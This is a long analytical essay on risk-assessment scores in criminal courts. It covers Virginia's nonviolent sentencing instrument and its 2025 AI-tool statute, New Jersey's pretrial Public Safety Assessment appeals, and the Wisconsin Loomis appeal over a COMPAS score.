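The score began as a way to save prison space. In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened terms for violent crime. The legislature asked a new sentencing commission whether a statistical instrument could identify the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders bound for incarceration, so that judges could give them another punishment. Pilot courts started using one in 1997 and courts statewide did so in July 2002, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

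The Nonviolent Risk Assessment covers people convicted of felony drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the ordinary guidelines recommend jail or prison. It leaves out anyone with a current or earlier violent felony conviction, anyone who distributed an ounce or more of cocaine, and anyone facing a mandatory minimum term. In the 2025 fiscal year, about 40% of nonviolent offenders were eligible.

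A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the guidelines worksheets after conviction. Slides by Richard Kern, the Commission's first director, show the order of the sections. Section A determines whether the guidelines call for prison. If they do, Section C determines the length of the prison term; otherwise, Section B determines whether they call for jail or probation. If the result is jail or prison, the officer or prosecutor then completes Section D, the risk assessment.

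The 2002 version gave points for age, sex, employment, marital status, the type of offence, additional offences, recent arrests, earlier felony convictions and earlier incarcerations. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier incarcerations added only nine (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019, working-paper version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*). The designers had derived the weights from data on which of 1,500 nonviolent offenders had a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. Around 2013 the Commission replaced this version with two instruments, one for drug offences and one for larceny and fraud. Both use age, sex and various parts of the criminal record, but not employment or marital status (Garrett and Monahan, 2020, *Judging Risk*).

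If the total is below a cut-off, the officer ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, just under the guidelines range. A judge can find the total in the worksheets, but they don't convert it into a chance of reoffending. The Commission chose the first cut-off to select the lowest-risk 25% and raised it by three points in 2004. In the 2025 fiscal year it received assessments for 4,225 people, of whom 49% were recommended for alternative punishment, about twice the original target.

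For a defendant facing more than a year in prison, a shorter term in a local jail counts as an "alternative". About a third of those who received an alternative in 2025 got one of these jail terms.

When the box is ticked, probation complies with the guidelines, and the ordinary prison term still complies too. The judge does not have to explain the choice between them, because Virginia requires written reasons only for a sentence outside the guidelines.

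### What the score did to sentences

Stevenson and Doleac matched the Commission's felony sentencing records to court records that gave race and sex. In their published article (2024), they conclude that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but that there was no detectable reduction in incarceration or improvement in public safety.

Like Albright in Kentucky, they first compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. In the *Online Appendix* (2023), the gap in sentence length is 1.75 months, with a standard error of 0.8 months, on an average sentence of a little under 11 months. The tick therefore had some effect, but its size is uncertain.

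The second comparison covered about 65,000 felony cases from the two years before and the two years after July 2002. It estimated the score's effect by comparing the change in sentences for eligible defendants with the change for ineligible ones. Sentences for eligible defendants did not fall relative to the others. Incarceration rose by 1 percentage point and sentence length by about 4%, but neither increase was statistically significant. These averages combined sentences that became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest.

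The legislature intended the score to be used only to reduce punishment. Judges, or prosecutors negotiating pleas, apparently took a blank box as a warning. A defendant who got a longer sentence for that reason would find it very hard to prove, because a blank box is not a recommendation and does not change the guidelines range.

Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders in 2001. A high score raises the top of the guidelines range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score changes nothing. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its adoption, according to the working paper, though this estimate is less certain than the others because there are far fewer rape cases. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they could cite a low score in their defense if a lenient sentence went wrong, which resembles Albright's account of blame in Kentucky.

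### Why reoffending did not fall

The share of eligible defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, from about 19%. The standard error is 0.5 points, so there may have been no change, but a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

No one should have expected a benefit as large as that. Ten percent of an average sentence is about a month. If the highest-scoring fifth had a 30% chance of reconviction, spread evenly over 36 months, an extra month in custody would prevent fewer than one reconviction per 100 of them, or under 0.2 per 100 eligible defendants. Any new offences by low-scoring people whom judges released earlier would reduce that benefit further. The study is good evidence that the score did not greatly improve public safety in Virginia, but it could not have detected a gain this small.

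The instrument also predicted poorly, with an AUC of 0.579, near the bottom of the range for sentencing tools. Stevenson and Doleac built a random forest with many more inputs, including race, and it reached only 0.591, so the designers had left out little that would have improved prediction. Prediction was difficult partly because everyone scored had committed a fairly similar offence, which makes people harder to rank by risk.

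The Commission's own figures suggest much better prediction. Garrett and Monahan report that when the Commission re-examined its instruments in 2012, 12% of lower-risk drug offenders had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 44% of higher-risk ones. If the two groups were equal in size, the tick-box alone would have an AUC of about 0.70. The figures may concern a different set of offenders, and the newer drug instrument may be an improvement, but the gap is still hard to explain because a model with far more information had an AUC only slightly above 0.58.

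Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend. Defendants sent to jail or prison because of the cut-off had fewer new convictions for up to seven years afterwards.

### Departures by age and race

Their preferred explanation is that judges had other aims, especially leniency towards young defendants, who are predicted to be higher risk but are traditionally considered less blameworthy.

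The appendix compares sentences for people with the same risk score, guidelines recommendation and judge. The percentages below are converted from its logarithmic estimates, which treat a sentence without custody as two weeks.

| Group | Difference in sentence |
|---|---|
| Young defendants | 23% shorter |
| Women | 12% shorter |
| Married defendants | 7% shorter |
| Unemployed defendants | 7% shorter |
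| Black defendants | 12% longer |

Some of this may come from the scoring rules. A young defendant starts with 13 points, so one with the same total as a 50-year-old usually has a lighter record, and a judge might respond to that record without thinking about age. The same applies to unemployed defendants. Controlling for the guidelines recommendation, which also depends on the record, removes part of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

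That explanation does not work for race, because race adds no points. The difference of about 12% remained after Stevenson and Doleac added a second risk score that did include race, so a belief that Black defendants were riskier than their scores indicated, if accurate, would not explain it. Details missing from the data, such as the terms of a plea agreement, might explain some of the difference.

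The score itself also favoured white defendants. They were 11 percentage points more likely to qualify as low risk than Black defendants with the same guidelines recommendation, mostly because of differences in earlier incarcerations, employment, sex and marital status. Statewide, adopting the score did not measurably widen the racial gap in sentences, though the working paper's estimates were consistent with an increase of 12%. The gap widened in the courts that responded most to the score.

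The working paper estimates that the score raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed the score in every case. The published article's simulations show a similar trade-off, with less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young defendants. Whether Virginia's judges undermined the score or corrected it depends on whether youth should count as a mitigating factor, which measures of accuracy can't settle.

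### Two decades of half-followed advice

Stevenson and Doleac found that the score's influence seemed to fade over time, as it did in bail courts in Kentucky and Travis County. The share of recommendations that judges followed shows no such decline. It was 44% in the early years, 42% in 2016 according to Garrett and Monahan, and 49% in the 2025 fiscal year. But judges would have given some of these defendants an alternative without any score, so the rate can stay stable while the score's effect shrinks. The instrument and the cut-off also changed over this period.

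Garrett and Monahan found very large differences between judges and between circuits. In their survey, a strong majority of Virginia judges accepted that risk should matter when sentencing eligible offenders. One judge who paid the worksheets little attention said, "I also don't go to psychics." Most respondents also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to incarceration. A judge in a county with no drug treatment programme may reject a recommended alternative because there is nowhere to send the defendant.

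Judges are also not responsible for every departure. About 90% of guidelines cases end in guilty pleas, often with a sentence the lawyers have already agreed on, and the score is available while they negotiate. Staff seem to skip the assessment more often when a plea agreement fixes the sentence.

### The same score for a rich and a poor defendant

The Virginia records cannot show how judges would have sentenced the same person without a score. An experiment can. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave 340 judges a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence. Chance determined which of four versions each judge read. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had left high school or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either included risk assessment information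 or did not. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary of the study, gives the chance that a judge chose jail or prison:

| | No risk information | Risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The same risk information led to harsher sentences for the labourer and milder ones for the technician. The average incarceration rate for the two hardly changed, from 52.7% to 52.8%, so a court that checked only its overall rate would have concluded that the information had no effect.

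Skeem and her co-authors suggest that judges without risk information treated poverty as a partial excuse, while those who had it focused more on future crime and saw poverty as a reason to expect more of it. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what the judges were thinking. With about 85 judges per version, each percentage could be off by roughly ten points either way. The researchers deliberately chose a case on the borderline between probation and custody, with a defendant at moderate to high risk of reoffending, and they expect weaker effects in a real courtroom.

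Virginia's sentences do not obviously show the same pattern. Unemployed defendants received slightly shorter sentences than employed defendants with the same score, but unemployment is only one aspect of poverty, and it added points to the score, which complicates the comparison. Judges also continued to favour young defendants after Virginia introduced the score. Perhaps judges are more used to accepting youth than poverty as an excuse, so a risk score is less likely to stop them from doing so.

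### What a defendant can appeal

The Code of Virginia's *Use of discretionary sentencing guidelines* (2023) sets the procedure for the worksheets. In nearly all felony cases, the judge must receive the appropriate worksheets, consider the guidelines and confirm both on the record. A judge who goes above or below the guidelines must file a written explanation. Under subsection F, a failure to follow any of these rules "shall not be reviewable on appeal" and cannot be grounds for any other challenge after conviction.

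A judge who never opens the worksheets therefore breaks the law, but the defendant cannot appeal on that ground. A low-risk defendant also cannot complain that the judge ignored the ticked box. According to vLex's *12.3 Discretionary Sentencing Guidelines*, a chapter for practitioners, using the guidelines does not violate the defendant's rights, and the recommended sentence is only one factor as long as the judge stays within the legislature's limits.

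An incorrect score is a harder case. Suppose an officer adds nine points for the incarcerations of another man with the same name. The total goes over the cut-off, the box stays blank, and the judge imposes 18 months, which is within both the guidelines and the statutory limits. If the defendant challenges the worksheet, the state can reply that the error is a failure to follow the guidelines procedure, which subsection F makes unreviewable.

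The defendant has a better argument under *Townsend v. Burke*, because a sentence based on a materially false criminal record violates due process. That claim comes from the U.S. Constitution, while subsection F concerns only failures to follow the section of the statute that contains it. But the defendant would still have to connect the error to the sentence, and the judge had no duty to mention the risk score.

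The best time to correct the score is before sentencing. The worksheets are open for inspection, and the parties receive them the same way they receive a presentence report. A defence lawyer can check each answer and recalculate the score, which Eric Loomis's lawyers could not do with COMPAS. An objection at the hearing might persuade the judge and would also preserve the due process claim.

### The 2025 law and its drafts

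Section 19.2-11.14 of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), applies to decisions from pretrial detention to parole. It defines a tool as any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. The system need not learn from data, so the definition avoids the dispute that arose in the Netherlands over whether OxRec counted as AI.

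Section D of the worksheets probably qualifies, since it is an algorithm that turns facts about a person into a recommendation. The bill's original title referred to "criminal justice risk assessments", which favours this reading. Sections A to C may then be covered too, as they also convert scored facts into a recommended sentence. On a narrower reading, "machine-based" also describes "algorithm", which would exclude a form an officer can complete with a pen.

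The section requires the judicial officer, or whoever else is responsible, to make the decision, and forbids any decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". It also makes the use of a recommendation or prediction subject to "any challenge or objection permitted by law".

Earlier drafts of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) went further.

| Version | Limit on using the tool | Must the record explain its use? | Challenge clause |
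|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, January 2025 | A qualified person must approve the output first, and no decision may rely solely on it without documented oversight | Yes, with the reason for accepting, changing or rejecting the output | No |
| House committee, January | The output may not be the sole basis for a decision | No | No |
| Passed by both chambers, February | No decision "solely on the basis" of the output | No | Yes |
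| Enacted, April | No decision without a human's involvement | No | Yes |

The Virginia General Assembly's printed substitute shows that the committee's text also left sentencing out of its list of covered decisions. The version passed in February restored it. Governor Youngkin then returned the bill with the weaker rule about human involvement. Plural Policy's *HB 1642* (2025) records that both chambers accepted the changes on 2 April with no votes against.

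A judge who announced that he or she always follows the worksheet's recommendation would have violated the February version but would arguably comply with the enacted law, because a human was involved. The defendant could argue that the judge had not really made the decision, which the law's first sentence requires, but the ordinary abuse-of-discretion standard already covers a judge who refuses to exercise judgment. The rejected sole-basis rule resembles the limit the Wisconsin Supreme Court had placed on COMPAS in *Loomis*.

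Dropping the duty to give reasons probably mattered more for appeals. Had the duty remained, the transcript would have contained the recommendation and the judge's response, even when the judge followed it. Some judges would no doubt have used a stock phrase, as Kentucky's bail judges did with "flight risk". But subsection F covers only the guidelines section, so a defendant could at least have argued on appeal that the reasons were missing.

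The effect of the challenge clause is less clear. Before the Governor's amendments, Pope's *How should Virginia courtrooms handle artificial intelligence?* reported that the bill would allow an objection in court or a challenge on appeal. *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), a summary for legislators by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, stated that the amendments removed the clause. The enacted law still contains a challenge clause, but it now mentions only the use of the tool's recommendations and predictions, not the use of the tool itself.

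The clause is unlikely to create a new ground of appeal, because the words "permitted by law" refer to challenges that some other rule already allows, such as an objection to a false conviction on the worksheet or a due process claim. A defence lawyer could argue that the clause must add something and that, because it was enacted later, it allows review of the use of risk scores despite subsection F. The state would answer that subsection F is part of the law that determines which challenges are permitted. The state's argument is stronger, since a legislature that wanted to repeal a bar on appeals could easily have named it.

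The requirement of a human decision-maker could support a new appeal only if software made the decision and nobody reviewed it. Section 19.2-11.14 has no equivalent of subsection F to prevent a court from hearing that complaint. This would hardly ever happen when a Virginia judge sentences someone, but it might happen with an automated decision about probation or prison supervision.

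## New Jersey: a bail score and appeals against detention

While Virginia bars appeals over its guidelines procedure, New Jersey gives anyone detained before trial the right to a prompt appeal and requires the judge to give written reasons for detention. Within 16 months of New Jersey's law taking effect, the state's appeals courts had decided four cases in which a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) came with a recommendation against release.

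The Criminal Justice Reform Act, which took effect on 1 January 2017, replaced a system that relied on money bail. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner (2017), in *State v. Habeeb Robinson*, cited a 2013 study which found that 12% of people in the county jails were there because they could not pay bail of $2,500 or less. Dangerous defendants who had money could post bail and be released. Voters had approved a constitutional amendment in 2014 that allowed detention without bail. Under the Act, a judge may still require money bail, but only if no other condition would bring the defendant back to court.

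### From arrest to appeal: the case of S.N.

New Jersey police charge a defendant either by summons, which lets the person go home, or by warrant, which sends the person to jail. While the person is in jail, a pretrial services officer prepares a Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and a judge must decide on release within 48 hours.

In March 2017, police obtained a warrant for S.N., a 50-year-old man accused of sexually assaulting his stepdaughter about five years earlier. His Public Safety Assessment (PSA) showed the lowest score, 1 out of 6, for both the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and it had no violence flag. It still stated "No Release Recommended", probably because the state's decision-making framework recommends against release for anyone charged with certain offences, including aggravated sexual assault, whatever their scores.

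A judge can detain a defendant only if the prosecutor asks for it, as the prosecutor did in S.N.'s case. A hearing normally follows within three days. If no grand jury has indicted the defendant, the prosecutor must first show probable cause, a well-grounded suspicion that the defendant committed the offence. The prosecutor must then show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would adequately guard against flight, danger to others or interference with the case. The law presumes release unless the charge is murder or could bring a life sentence, and neither was true of S.N.'s charge.

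The prosecutor argued that S.N. might flee because he had US and Canadian citizenship and a biological mother in Canada, and might pressure the girl because he knew where she lived. The defence answered that S.N. had a job, no criminal record and adoptive parents in New Jersey. He did not know where his biological mother lived and had once obtained a restraining order against her.

The judge ordered detention and wrote down the reasons, as the law requires. They included that the charge was a first-degree violent offence, that it fell under the No Early Release Act (which makes people serve 85% of their sentence), and that dual citizenship created a high risk of flight. The judge also listed "Release not recommended" as a reason.

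The Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeal court, reversed the order. Prosecutors then appealed to the New Jersey Supreme Court, which blocked S.N.'s release until after it heard argument in September. The law provides for an expedited appeal, but S.N. appears to have spent about six months in jail before winning his.

In *State v. S.N.*, Justice Lee Solomon (2018) held that the trial judge had abused her discretion. The judge had relied almost entirely on the charge, although it carried a presumption of release. She had accepted the prosecutor's general claims about what defendants in such cases tend to do, without evidence that S.N. had ever interfered with anyone. She had also reasoned that S.N. might obstruct the case because she saw it as one person's word against another's, although weak evidence usually favours release. The court sent the case back to the trial court to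 set conditions of release.

S.N. had asked for independent review, which most federal appeal courts apply to detention orders. Solomon chose the more deferential abuse of discretion standard, partly because trial judges see the witnesses and get a feel for the case. That reason is weak when nobody testifies, as in many detention hearings, because the appeal court reads the same papers as the trial judge. But even under this standard, an appeal court owes no deference to a detention decision that lacks specific supporting facts, and that condition protected S.N.

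### What the defence must receive

A defendant needs to see a score before challenging it at a hearing three days away. Habeeb Robinson was charged with murder. His PSA included scores of 3 for missed court dates and 4 for new arrests, a violence flag, and a recommendation against release. The prosecutor relied on that recommendation, Robinson's record, and the presumption of detention for murder. The trial judge ordered the prosecutor to hand over more of the evidence, and the appeal was about that order, not how much the score should count.

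Rabner held that the defence must receive the PSA, the sworn statement setting out probable cause, and the police reports and witness statements behind it. It must also receive statements and reports supporting any claim about risk that the prosecutor makes at the hearing, and all evidence that favours the defendant. The court upheld the trial judge's order but let the prosecutor withhold a surveillance video until later in the case. Rabner reasoned that a detention hearing should not become a small trial. In another case, a judge had ordered the prosecution to produce footage from 25 police body cameras within days.

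Justice Barry Albin dissented from the new rule because it allowed a prosecutor to withhold a tape and supply only a written summary, even if the tape was the only evidence of the crime. The ruling gives the defence more access to the score itself. A defence lawyer receives the PSA's answers and can check that the score was added up correctly, but the answers are of limited use to a lawyer who does not know how the form defines the questions.

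### Low scores and a missing juvenile record

C.W., aged 20, was accused of attempting to sexually assault an 11-year-old neighbour. He scored 1 for risk of missing court and 2 for risk of new arrest, with no violence flag, because the PSA counts only the adult record. As a juvenile, C.W. had committed a similar offence and broken probation twice, and a court had ordered three years in a detention centre. The state had also placed him in the highest of its three risk tiers for sex offenders, although another court had sent part of that classification back for reconsideration.

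The trial judge released C.W. to home detention with electronic monitoring, against the PSA's recommendation. The law requires judges to explain such a departure in writing, but the judge supplied a written statement only after the Appellate Division ordered one. The statement mentioned the low scores but not the recommendation.

In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.*, Judge Jack Sabatino (2017) wrote that the appeal court could not tell how much the scores had influenced the decision. The scores were not very informative because they left out C.W.'s juvenile offences and because he had little chance to miss court dates while he was locked up. A judge may consider a juvenile record but should give it less weight than adult convictions.

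The recommendation's wording may have added to the confusion. It read "Release Not Recommended" and then listed the conditions to impose if the judge released C.W. anyway, which a reader could take as two equal options. The judiciary dropped the second part that March. C.W.'s lawyers also argued that the framework produced this recommendation automatically in sexual assault cases. Sabatino answered that the judge would still have to explain departing from it.

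The court refused both the prosecution's request to order detention and the defence's request to uphold the release. It told the trial judge to reconsider the case on a fuller record, and C.W. stayed at home under the existing conditions in the meantime.

### When the charge produces the recommendation

Hassan Travis was charged with first-degree robbery after a shooting in which nobody was hurt. He had no convictions and scored 1 and 1, but the framework recommended against release because of the charge. A court rule at the time allowed judges to treat such a recommendation as sufficient evidence for detention. A robbery charge alone could therefore lead to detention, even though the legislature had given people accused of robbery a presumption of release. The judge detained Travis, citing the recommendation and several other reasons.

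*State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (Rabner, 2018) held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention alone, except for murder and offences that carry a life sentence, and the court rewrote the rule that day. Prosecutors wanted to keep the old rule for recommendations that resulted from high scores, but the court decided that having two rules would cause mistakes. Judges may still "rely heavily" on any recommendation as part of a wider assessment. Travis had by then pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, so the court dismissed his appeal without deciding whether his detention had been lawful.

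Jonathan Mercedes, whose case the court decided in the same opinion, had been released by a judge who rejected two recommendations against it. Police had arrested Mercedes over a shooting in July 2017 and found heroin in the car he was driving. He therefore had two PSAs, which used the same criminal record:

| | Missed court date | New arrest | Violence flag | Pending charge counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
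| Shooting case | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Heroin case | 5 | 6 | No | Yes |

The heroin assessment counted the shooting as a pending charge. The trial judge questioned this because police had not arrested Mercedes for the shooting before the day they found the heroin. Rabner agreed it was a mistake. The state defines a pending charge as one that, for example, has a future court date or is waiting for a grand jury. The error may have come from a form that gave the arrest date as 8 August instead of 4 August. Without the error, the scores would presumably have been 4 and 4, as in the shooting case, since neither score depends on the current charge.

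The judge and the lawyers may not have had the definition at the hearing. The judiciary later posted it on its website. A defence lawyer without it could have added up the points correctly and still missed the error.

The judge had also made mistakes. He had treated two drug convictions as one because Mercedes was sentenced for both on the same day, and had given little weight to nine missed court dates. He had also doubted an informant's reliability, an issue that courts normally leave for a later hearing. Rabner could not tell how much these points had affected the decision, so the case went back to the judge for reconsideration. Mercedes remained in custody under an earlier order blocking his release, whereas C.W. had remained at home because of the same uncertainty about a judge's reasoning.

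### What written reasons reveal and what they can hide

The written order in S.N.'s case let the appeal court compare each reason for detention with the evidence. It showed, for example, that the claimed risk of flight rested on a passport and a mother S.N. could not find. Without reasons, the court would have seen only that a judge had detained S.N. on a very serious charge, which another judge might reasonably have done. In C.W.'s case, the gap in the judge's explanation was itself grounds for sending the case back.

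A judge can also present one fact as several reasons. In S.N.'s order, the seriousness of the offence, the violence, the No Early Release Act and probably the recommendation all came from the same charge. Solomon noticed this, but a more carefully written order might have survived the appeal. The ruling in Mercedes's case does not prevent this double counting, because a judge may still give weight to both the charge and a recommendation based on it.

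A list of reasons also does not show which reason decided the case. Rabner allowed people already in jail to reopen their hearings if the judge had relied solely on a recommendation based on the charge. New Jersey Courts (2018) then instructed that a hearing could not be reopened on this ground if the order clearly gave several reasons, and that an ambiguous order required a transcript. A defendant could not use the ruling if the judge had in fact based the decision on the recommendation but added a routine remark about flight risk.

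Albin agreed with the result in Mercedes's case but was still concerned that judges must explain why they rejected the framework's advice when they release someone accused of robbery, even though the law presumes release. He hoped the court would reconsider the framework. But the legislature has since required a recommendation against release for certain gun charges, in a 2022 amendment.

Legislators later asked how many defendants had been denied release because of the gun amendments. New Jersey Courts replied in 2026 that the amendments require only a recommendation against release and that judges still decide. In the year to June 2025, police used a warrant for 146 charges under the listed gun laws, and 74 of those charges (51%) involved defendants who were detained. One defendant can have several charges, and the figures do not show how often prosecutors asked for detention. Even so,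 they suggest that a recommendation against release does not automatically lead to detention.

### Departures in one courtroom

Torres, Vaughn and Williams observed 330 cases at virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom for *Detention or Dissent* (2025). They found that departures from the PSA's recommendations were common. Most defendants were either detained or released under the strictest monitoring, even when their assessed risk was lower.

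This suggests that when judges departed from the framework, they were often stricter than it recommended, as in New York. But a strict decision is not always a departure, because the framework recommends against release for some people with the lowest scores. The sample also leaves out defendants the prosecutor was content to release, so it provides little evidence of how judges treat ordinary defendants.

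Signs of danger, including the number of alleged offences and whether the defendant was already on monitoring, helped predict when judges would depart from the advice. Torres and colleagues connect this to the theory of focal concerns, which holds that judges with limited information concentrate on a few matters such as blame and danger. Some of this may again be double counting, because a person on pretrial monitoring usually has a pending charge, which the PSA already counts.

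Judges also depart from the recommendation to be more lenient, sometimes citing the scores as a reason. In one case described by the New Jersey Appellate Division, a judge found that a defendant who had pointed a gun at several people posed a high risk of danger. The judge still ordered strict home detention instead of jail, citing the low scores and the absence of a violence flag or pending charges.

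### What the statewide figures can show

In 2017, police charged 44,319 defendants by warrant, according to Rabner. Prosecutors sought detention for 19,366 of them, and judges granted it in 8,043 cases. This was 57% of the cases that reached a hearing and 18% of everyone charged by warrant.

The table combines a comparison of 2014 and 2017 that Law360 reported with later figures from a New Jersey Courts report covering 2022 to 2024. An indictable charge is roughly what other states call a felony. The last row gives the share of cases that ended by October of the following year.

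| Year of charge | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court appearance rate | 92.7% | 89.4% | Over 97% | Over 90% |
| New indictable charge while released | 12.7% | 13.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Case finished in time | – | 78.2% | 47.7% | 46.9% |

Only about 1% of defendants released in 2023 were charged with another offence in the most serious violent and firearms categories. The first change in the table, from 2014 to 2017, was small, although the state had almost stopped using money bail. This is useful evidence about the reform as a whole, but it cannot show what the PSA contributed, because the state introduced detention without bail, pretrial monitoring and deadlines for trial at the same time, and police also began to release more people with a summons.

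The later rise in new charges is just as hard to interpret. The pandemic stopped jury trials, so defendants spent longer on release and had more time to be arrested. Suppose 1.5% of released defendants get a new charge each month. About 13% will have had one after nine months and about 19% after 14 months, even though nobody has become more dangerous. New expungement laws also removed many low-level cases from the data, and defendants in those cases were generally less likely to be rearrested. Appearance rates may have risen in 2020 because defendants could attend by phone or video.

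New Jersey Courts also reports that the PSA "works as intended". Among people released in 2023, 10.9% of those with a new-arrest score of 1 were charged with a new offence, compared with 66.2% of those with a score of 6. The violence flag was less precise: 20.3% of flagged people were charged with a new violent offence, compared with 7.7% of the rest. These results show that the PSA ranks released defendants by risk, but they do not measure whether it improves judges' decisions.

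Comparing judges with and without the PSA would be difficult using these records, because the score has effects before a judge sees it. Police receive a preliminary version, which helps determine whether a defendant gets a summons or a warrant. Prosecutors then decide whose detention to request, and their practices vary widely. In 2024, prosecutors in Atlantic County sought detention for 77.7% of eligible defendants, according to BreakingAC, a local news site, while the statewide figure was 42.8%.

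## Wisconsin: the Loomis appeal over a COMPAS score

A Wisconsin judge had three COMPAS scores before him when he sent Eric Loomis to prison in 2013. Loomis's lawyer could not check them against a published list of points, as a New Jersey defence lawyer can with a PSA score. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and let judges go on using COMPAS, but it limited what the scores may decide and required written warnings with them.

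### Three high scores and a refusal of probation

Someone fired from a car in La Crosse on 11 February 2013. Prosecutors believed that Loomis was driving and that Michael Vang was the shooter. Loomis said that he drove the car only after the shooting, when Vang came to his home and asked for a ride, and the two of them briefly fled from police.

Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious ones, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dismissed the other three but had them "read in". Under this Wisconsin practice, the judge may consider the dismissed charges at sentencing, and the state promises not to prosecute them later.

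A corrections agent then wrote a presentence report and attached Loomis's COMPAS results, a chart whose three bars showed a high risk of pretrial misconduct, of any new offence and of a violent offence. The report included a warning against using the scores to choose between prison and probation or to decide how harsh the sentence should be. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that all three scores were factors in choosing the sentence, even the pretrial score, although the pretrial stage was over.

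Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Horne refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release. The maximum for the two offences was seventeen and a half years.

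Horne had plenty of other reasons. Schimel and Remington (2016) told the Supreme Court on the state's behalf, in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent*, that Horne also mentioned Loomis's almost continuous history of serious crime, patchy employment, drug problems and failure to take responsibility.

At the same hearing, Horne sentenced Loomis in a separate case about prescription pills, wrongly believing that the pills had caused a death. The defence later pointed out the mistake, the prosecution agreed, and Horne changed that sentence without an appeal. This was possible because the defence could say exactly what was wrong, which it could not do for an error inside the COMPAS formula.

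### The expert witness and the judge's second explanation

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In January 2015 his expert witness, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified that corrections departments had originally used COMPAS to plan budgets and to match people with community programmes. Thompson thought that judges who saw the bar charts ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous a person was. He said the judges did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

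The state called no witnesses, but Thompson conceded that all the information COMPAS measures is relevant to sentencing, that judges could use the tool to identify treatment needs, and that statistical tools combined with professional judgment produce the best decisions.

Thompson also testified that the scores for new offences and for violence used only current age, age at first offence and criminal history. Northpointe's guide, which the Supreme Court later cited, also mentioned some use of criminal associates and substance abuse. The testimony and the guide therefore seem inconsistent about which facts counted, apart from any question of how much weight each fact received.

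Horne refused to resentence Loomis. He said the scores had been "simply corroborative" and that without them "the sentence would have been exactly the same". But at an earlier hearing he had said that judges regularly received training in using COMPAS to choose between prison and community supervision. Rosenberg (2015) quoted this remark to the Supreme Court in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* as evidence that Wisconsin judges were using the tool in the way the presentence report warned against.

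### The secret formula

Loomis's first due process argument relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, in which a judge had used part of a presentence report that the defence never saw. *Gardner* was a death penalty case, but Wisconsin's court of appeals had applied its reasoning to a non-capital sentence in *State v. Skaff* (1989). Northpointe treated the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret, and Rosenberg compared Loomis to a defendant who may read the recommended sentence in a presentence report but not the findings behind it.

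Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, answered that Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct any wrong answer and use other facts to argue that the scores were too high.

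Loomis never claimed that any answer in his COMPAS assessment was wrong. In the court of appeals, Schimel and Remington (2015) argued for the state in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* that he had not even claimed to be a low risk, so at best he had shown that the scores might be inaccurate. Loomis responded in his *Reply Brief* (2015) that he objected to any use of COMPAS at sentencing, not to inaccurate facts about him. The state's point is fair under *Townsend v. Burke*, which concerned specific false statements about a criminal record. But a defendant who cannot see the formula cannot say which part of it is mistaken.

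Checking the answers also doesn't show how the formula weights them. Glenn Rodríguez had the same problem with a wrong answer on his COMPAS form in New York. Suppose Loomis's form had listed 12 arrests when he had nine. The mistake wouldn't matter if the formula treats everyone with more than five arrests the same, but if each arrest adds to the score, correcting the mistake might lower his score from high to medium.

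Wisconsin's rules would help this hypothetical defendant. Once a defendant proves that information was inaccurate and that the judge relied on it, the state must prove that the error was harmless, which would also be difficult without knowing the formula's weights. Secrecy does more harm to a defendant like Loomis, whose answers were apparently correct and who objected to the formula itself.

Federal government lawyers who later reviewed the case could not tell from the record whether the 21 questions covered everything that went into the scores. Loomis did not dispute that he could have obtained any other information used.

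Bradley's best reply is that the judge in *Gardner* knew things the defence did not, whereas nobody in Horne's courtroom knew how COMPAS weighted its inputs. This answers the complaint that the judge was keeping something from the defendant. It is a poor answer to the complaint about accuracy, because a judge who does not know how a score works cannot tell when to distrust it.

According to Justice Shirley Abrahamson's separate opinion, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers at oral argument how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court declined the offer without explanation. Abrahamson called this a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get."

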